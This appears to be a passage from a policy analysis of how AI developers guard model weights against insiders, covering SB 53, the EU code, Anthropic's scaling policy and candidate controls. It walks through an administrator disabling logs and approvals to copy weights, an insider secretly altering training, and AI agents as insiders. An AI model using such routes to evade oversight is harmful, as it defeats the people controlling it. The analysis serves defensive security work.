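The law requires the developer to describe how it secures unreleased weights against unauthorized modification or transfer by "internal or external parties", so the developer can't describe only its defenses against hackers. But the law sets no minimum level of protection against either group.

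A developer might publish this statement: "Engineers need a colleague's approval to access the weights, and we log what they do. We do not claim that these measures would stop a determined engineer." The statement would probably satisfy the requirement, because it describes the developer's practices toward internal parties. The developer would have excluded the same people as Anthropic's footnote 11 does, and complied with the law by disclosing the exclusion. A developer that wrote nothing about its own staff would have a much weaker case.

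Because developers have a legal duty to follow the framework, these descriptions bind them more than a voluntary promise would. If the developer in the example let engineers skip the approval, it could be breaking the law even if nobody stole anything. This helps outsiders, who otherwise have to trust the company. But the duty may also make developers more cautious about what they promise. One forgotten account could put a company in breach if it had published "no single employee can take our weights", a risk it would be unlikely to face if it had published only "we monitor access". The law may therefore encourage developers to list controls without saying which insiders those controls can stop.

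### The EU's code of practice

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, requires more. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must set a security goal that specifies which attackers their measures are meant to stop, which amounts to a scope clause, and those attackers must include insiders.

A signatory therefore can't leave out insiders altogether. It is less clear whether it could cover only those without access to weights, because the code doesn't divide insiders that way. One measure suggests that it couldn't, since it requires signatories to check the backgrounds of employees and contractors who have access to unreleased weights or might reasonably get it. These are largely the people Anthropic calls sophisticated insiders, and requiring checks on them would be odd if a signatory could exclude them from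 its goal.

The code also requires signatories to take measures that meet their own goal. This goes beyond California's duty to describe and follow an approach, but it doesn't set a fixed level of protection such as SL3. A signatory could set a goal that covers engineers with access, screen and train them, and conclude that this was enough. The code doesn't specify what share of attempted thefts the measures should stop, or how many colluding employees they should withstand.

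| | California's SB 53 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer has to do about insiders | Describe how it secures weights against internal parties, and follow that description | Include insider threats in a security goal, and take measures to meet it |
| Fixed level of protection | None | None |
| Could it exclude staff with access to weights? | Probably, if it describes its approach to them honestly | Doubtful, though it could include them and rely on modest measures |

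OpenAI's public document names insider threats and lists measures against them, but does not state which attackers those measures should be able to stop. OpenAI describes the document as a public summary of the fuller framework it keeps under the code. The full version may contain a precise security goal, in which case European regulators could know which insiders OpenAI claims to stop, while its customers and the public do not.

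## What it would take to cover staff with the highest access

In February 2026, Anthropic recommended a much stricter standard to the AI industry, nine months after it stopped claiming protection against engineers who can reach its weights. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) recommends that once AI can automate the work of large research teams, "even malicious employees and other insiders with maximal levels of access" should gain no significant help in causing a catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to require internal rules on how staff may use models, backed by compartmentalization, controls or monitoring that are hard to evade. The rules would apply to contractors, the most privileged engineers and the chief executive.

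### A recommendation Anthropic has not adopted

The policy lists dangers in a table with two columns of remedies, one for Anthropic's own plans and one for "ambitious industry-wide recommendations". The sentence about insiders is in the second column. Anthropic wrote that it can't commit to following that column unilaterally. It expects to keep meeting the recommendations anyway for two other dangers, sabotage by AI systems and AI help with known kinds of weapons, but it gave no such assurance about insiders with maximal access.

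The recommendation could still constrain Anthropic in two situations. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead of every competitor, it promises to delay development until it has a strong argument along the recommended lines. If it has strong evidence that all its leading competitors can make such arguments, it promises to match their overall reduction of risk. The commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* points out that neither promise applies when Anthropic has a close rival with worse safety measures, and describes this as the most likely case.

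Anthropic would also judge its own argument. Its chief executive helps approve each Risk Report, and so would help decide whether the company had shown it could restrain the chief executive. An outside reviewer must examine the report if it covers a model past the research threshold and the public version omits important information.

### Misuse and modification

The recommendation covers more than theft. An insider who wants help with an attack may not need to steal a model, because the company's internal tools are less restricted than its products. She could also secretly alter the next model's training so that the model serves her purposes, then let the company distribute it. Limits on outgoing data would not prevent either, because the weights stay under the company's control in the first case and the company itself sends them out in the second.

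So a developer could prove that no employee can steal its weights and still fall well short of the recommendation. Meeting the recommendation does require making the weights hard to steal, because a stolen copy would give a malicious employee the same dangerous abilities. For the same stage of AI progress, Anthropic also recommends security roughly at RAND's SL4 against thieves backed by leading states.

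### When the recommendation would apply

Anthropic kept the wording about insiders through version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, but it changed the threshold that triggers it. In February the test was whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Version 3.4 has two tests, and a model crosses the threshold by meeting either:

- It could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.
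- The pace of AI progress has doubled or will soon double, and automated research plausibly explains much of the increase.

Anthropic would not consider the second test met if AI were dramatically speeding up research but something else, such as a chip shortage, held overall progress steady. That makes sense for a threshold meant to detect runaway acceleration, but it is a poor guide to the risk from insiders. A model's abilities determine what a malicious engineer can do with it, and a chip shortage would not change those abilities.

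Anthropic judged in August 2026 that its models had not reached the threshold, according to a Benzinga article carried by Webull. But in its October roadmap, Anthropic considered it plausible that its systems could automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* had asked for another, lower threshold. Anthropic itself wrote that earlier thresholds with less demanding measures "may be sensible", but it had not added any by version 3.4. Its recommendations for the most privileged staff therefore apply only at a point when it expects AI to already be transforming research.

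### The Frontier Safety Roadmap

Anthropic's plans for this stage are in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that it calls ambitious but not binding. Four of the goals are relevant to staff with privileged access.

| Goal | Due | Position on October 19, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Central records of all critical AI development, which AI searches for threats and worrying behavior by insiders | January 1, 2027 | Under way |
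| A strong majority of a long list of security improvements | July 1, 2027 | Under way, with data-center physical security and platform security added |
| A small prototype of research under extreme security | September 30, 2026 | Broadly achieved, without matching physical security |
| A way to verify which weights produced an output | September 30, 2026 | Prototype running on live systems |

The central records could help address misuse and modification as well as theft, because Anthropic also wants to search them for training that departs from its published principles for Claude. It counts AI systems as insiders, as well as people. But Anthropic aims only to be "moving toward" complete records by January, so it could meet the deadline while the logs still leave out some staff, as they left out one employee when an agent deleted a large number of jobs. The wider security improvements are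 due in July 2027, perhaps after the threshold they are meant to prepare for has been reached.

The fourth project addresses modification most directly. Anthropic's prototype checks that a model's answers come from a particular set of weights, so an altered model swapped in by an insider should fail. Anthropic also added cryptographic signatures to all its internal model traffic, which have already exposed one rare and harmless fault. These checks start from weights that the company believes are sound. If an insider has already corrupted the training, the altered weights become the approved ones and every check passes.

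Anthropic had considered other projects that would have done more about insiders. Its February list, which Anthropic keeps in an archive of past goals, included three:

- continuous vetting of people in high-risk roles
- a system in which even researchers reach models only through an interface, never the raw weights
- a study of whether the company could use confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted in memory while a machine works on it, throughout its research

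None was among the two projects it chose, though it may have pursued some of them outside the roadmap.

### An administrator who can change the controls

The hardest person to cover is someone who runs the controls. Suppose an administrator can edit the approval system, the logging software and the limit on outgoing data. One night she marks her own request as approved, stops the logs and raises the limit to 1 gigabit per second. At that speed, the two terabytes of weights in the earlier example take 4.4 hours to copy. She restores every setting by morning. Every control worked as configured, and the only trace may be a gap in the logs that she can explain as maintenance.

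A fourth control that monitors the other three doesn't solve the problem if she, or any other single person, runs it. A developer has to ensure that no single person has the final say. It can do this by dividing the powers, building some decisions into hardware, cutting the machines off from other networks, or keeping records outside the company's control.

The most familiar answer is to divide the powers, so that one team runs the approval system, another the logs and a third the data limit. As an invented example, suppose twelve administrators each have a 0.001 chance of being willing to steal in a given year. If all twelve hold all three powers, the chance that at least one is willing is 1 − 0.999^12, or about 1.2 percent. If they work in three teams of four and a thief needs help from every team, the chance that every team has a willing member is (1 − 0.999^4)^3, or about 1 in 16 million.

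That second figure is unrealistically low, because somebody has to decide who belongs to which team, and usually a few people run the identity system that grants these roles. If either of two such people could quietly assign herself all three roles, the chance that one of them is willing is about 0.2 percent, far higher than the figure for the teams. The developer therefore has to protect changes to the roles more carefully than anything else, for instance by requiring several approvals and a day's delay. Dividing powers needs no new technology, and Anthropic may already do it, but it has not published how many people can change its controls acting alone.

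The second answer uses hardware to help control access to the weights. The developer stores the weights only in encrypted form. When a machine starts, its processor computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs it with a key built into the chip. A separate server checks the fingerprint against a list of approved programs and releases the decryption key only if it finds a match. The processor then keeps the decrypted weights in protected memory that even the machine's administrator can't read. If the administrator installs a program that copies the weights, the fingerprint changes and the server doesn't release the key.

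This works only if the chip has no exploitable flaws and its maker is honest. The list of approved programs must also be trustworthy, because an approved program that can print the weights will do so for anyone allowed to run it. Whoever can edit the list poses the same kind of risk as an administrator, so edits need several approvers. Cloud providers already sell such machines, which suit the software that serves finished models because it changes fairly slowly. Research code changes all day, and each version would need a new approval. The feasibility study that Anthropic passed over was supposed to determine whether the method can cover a whole research program, which is still an open question.

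If no cable connects an isolated network to the internet, an administrator can't send weights out by editing a rule. She could still walk out with a drive, so the developer has to trust the guards and the searches at the door, which Anthropic left for later when it built its prototype. The developer also has to trust whoever controls the few remaining links, such as the "green lines" in Anthropic's design, which allow limited remote connections. Anthropic had doubts in May, but by October it had listed the controls it would need and begun adding them to its live systems.

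An outside party could also hold the logs. If each record leaves the company as soon as the machine writes it, an administrator can stop further records from being sent but can't erase those already sent, and the gap would itself be suspicious. To avoid revealing its research, the developer can send only a short code computed from each record and the code before it. If anyone later changes a record, it will no longer produce the code that the outsider holds. Browser makers already use public logs built on similar principles to catch wrongly issued website certificates.

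The codes can't show that a record was true when the machine wrote it, and they don't stop a theft in progress. Their main benefit is that they work against people who outrank the security team. Anthropic's roadmap doesn't include an outside holder for its logs, but the company has committed to embedding independent evaluators with deeper access than outsiders usually get, and they would be natural candidates for that role.

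### A chief executive who can give orders

A chief executive probably can't edit the data limit, but can order the staff who control it to change it and replace those who refuse. Three teams that report to the same executive offer less protection against that executive than against one another. Hardware and isolated networks have the same weakness, since someone with authority over the whole company can order staff to approve a program or connect a cable.

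Controls on executives depend on whether staff can safely refuse an order and report it. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, staff can report suspected breaches anonymously, the company promises to protect them from retaliation, and it can't use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. If a report concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one board member must receive it. The policy has no matching rule for reports about the chief executive, though Anthropic's separate policy on reporting may include one. To cover its chief executive, a developer could also require a board member or outside trustee to consent before anyone weakens the main controls.

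### Costs to research

In the May 2025 discussion of Anthropic's exclusion, one participant asked how security could slow research, and another replied with two examples. Whenever a researcher did anything unusual with the weights, a randomly chosen second person would inspect all the code and commands in detail. The data center and the office would also have no internet connection. The participant who replied considered stronger physical security a minor difficulty.

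The first measure goes much further than Anthropic's system, which requires approval of a request before work begins. It would catch an engineer who gets access for a genuine task and then starts copying files. It would also take a lot of skilled labor. Suppose 100 researchers work 40 hours a week, spend ten of those hours working directly on the weights, and need half an hour of inspection for each of those ten hours. The inspections would take 500 hours a week, or 12.5 percent of the group's time, not counting the time spent waiting for an inspector. If better internal tools cut the direct work to two hours per researcher, inspections would take 2.5 percent. The labor required therefore depends largely on how well a developer has already reduced the need for direct access.

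The productivity lost by working offline is harder to estimate, because researchers constantly download software, read papers and use outside services. Anthropic has given no figures from the prototypes it built to measure this loss, and no other AI developer appears to have published a measurement. Claims that such security would severely slow research, or barely affect it, are guesses for now.

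The recommendation would take effect when AI was making research much faster, so a developer could lose an eighth of its researchers' time and still move faster than before. But it would fall behind a rival that skipped the controls. Anthropic cites this kind of competition as its reason for not committing on its own to the recommendations. Rules that applied to every leading developer would remove much of this problem, and they would be easier to justify if Anthropic published what its prototypes had cost.

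### Evidence that would support a claim

The most direct test is to give hired attackers the access of a privileged employee and ask them to steal a dummy file as large as the weights. Anthropic has published no results from the simulated insider attacks it planned in 2024. In the nearest public example, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring of AI agents and found weaknesses, but the test did not target the weights.

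A few failed test thefts would be weak evidence that the controls work. If 20 independent attempts all fail, the chance of success per attempt could still be as high as 14 percent, because a thief with that chance would fail 20 times in a row about 5 percent of the time (0.86^20 ≈ 0.05). Showing with the same confidence that the chance is below 5 percent would take 59 failures in a row. The testers would also need the knowledge of someone who had run the systems for years, so a developer might pair them with one of its own administrators. To test the controls on executives, the testers could, with the board's agreement, send an improper order from the chief executive's account and see who carried it out.

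Tests sample only some routes, so an independent auditor should also examine every exception. The auditor would need a list of the accounts, emergency procedures and settings that let anyone bypass a control, and the power to check that list against the live systems. Anthropic's annual compliance review wouldn't do this, because it covers procedures, not results. Its external reviews of Risk Reports come closer, because reviewers see everything except what the company must withhold for legal reasons. They would presumably see the caveats on six security controls that *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* found blacked out.

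Such a reviewer can reach an unwelcome conclusion. Anthropic gave the nonprofit METR non-public material on its February 2026 Risk Report, which rated the catastrophic risk from automated research as very low. METR concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this rating. But METR was assessing what models can do, and auditing administrators takes different skills. Anthropic's criteria for selecting reviewers include expertise in testing models for dangerous abilities but don't mention insider security. Since July the company has allowed different reviewers to take different sections, so it could give the section on weights to a specialist.

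Employees can check the public version too. Anthropic now promises to show the full report to at least 200 of them, instead of all staff with regular clearance as it previously promised. It made the change partly because some details were sensitive enough that they needed to be restricted to fewer people. The smaller audience reduces the chance of a leak but leaves fewer people who could notice that a published claim omits an important exception.

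Finally, a developer could publish the number of people who can request access, which would help outsiders judge ordinary insider risk. For administrators, a more useful number is the size of the smallest group that could defeat all the controls. If one person could do it, the developer can't claim to have covered its most privileged staff, however many approvals everyone else needs. If it would take three people who report to different executives, the developer has a modest claim that an auditor can test. The count should include any AI agent that can use an administrator's permissions without asking, since Anthropic's policy treats AI systems as insiders.
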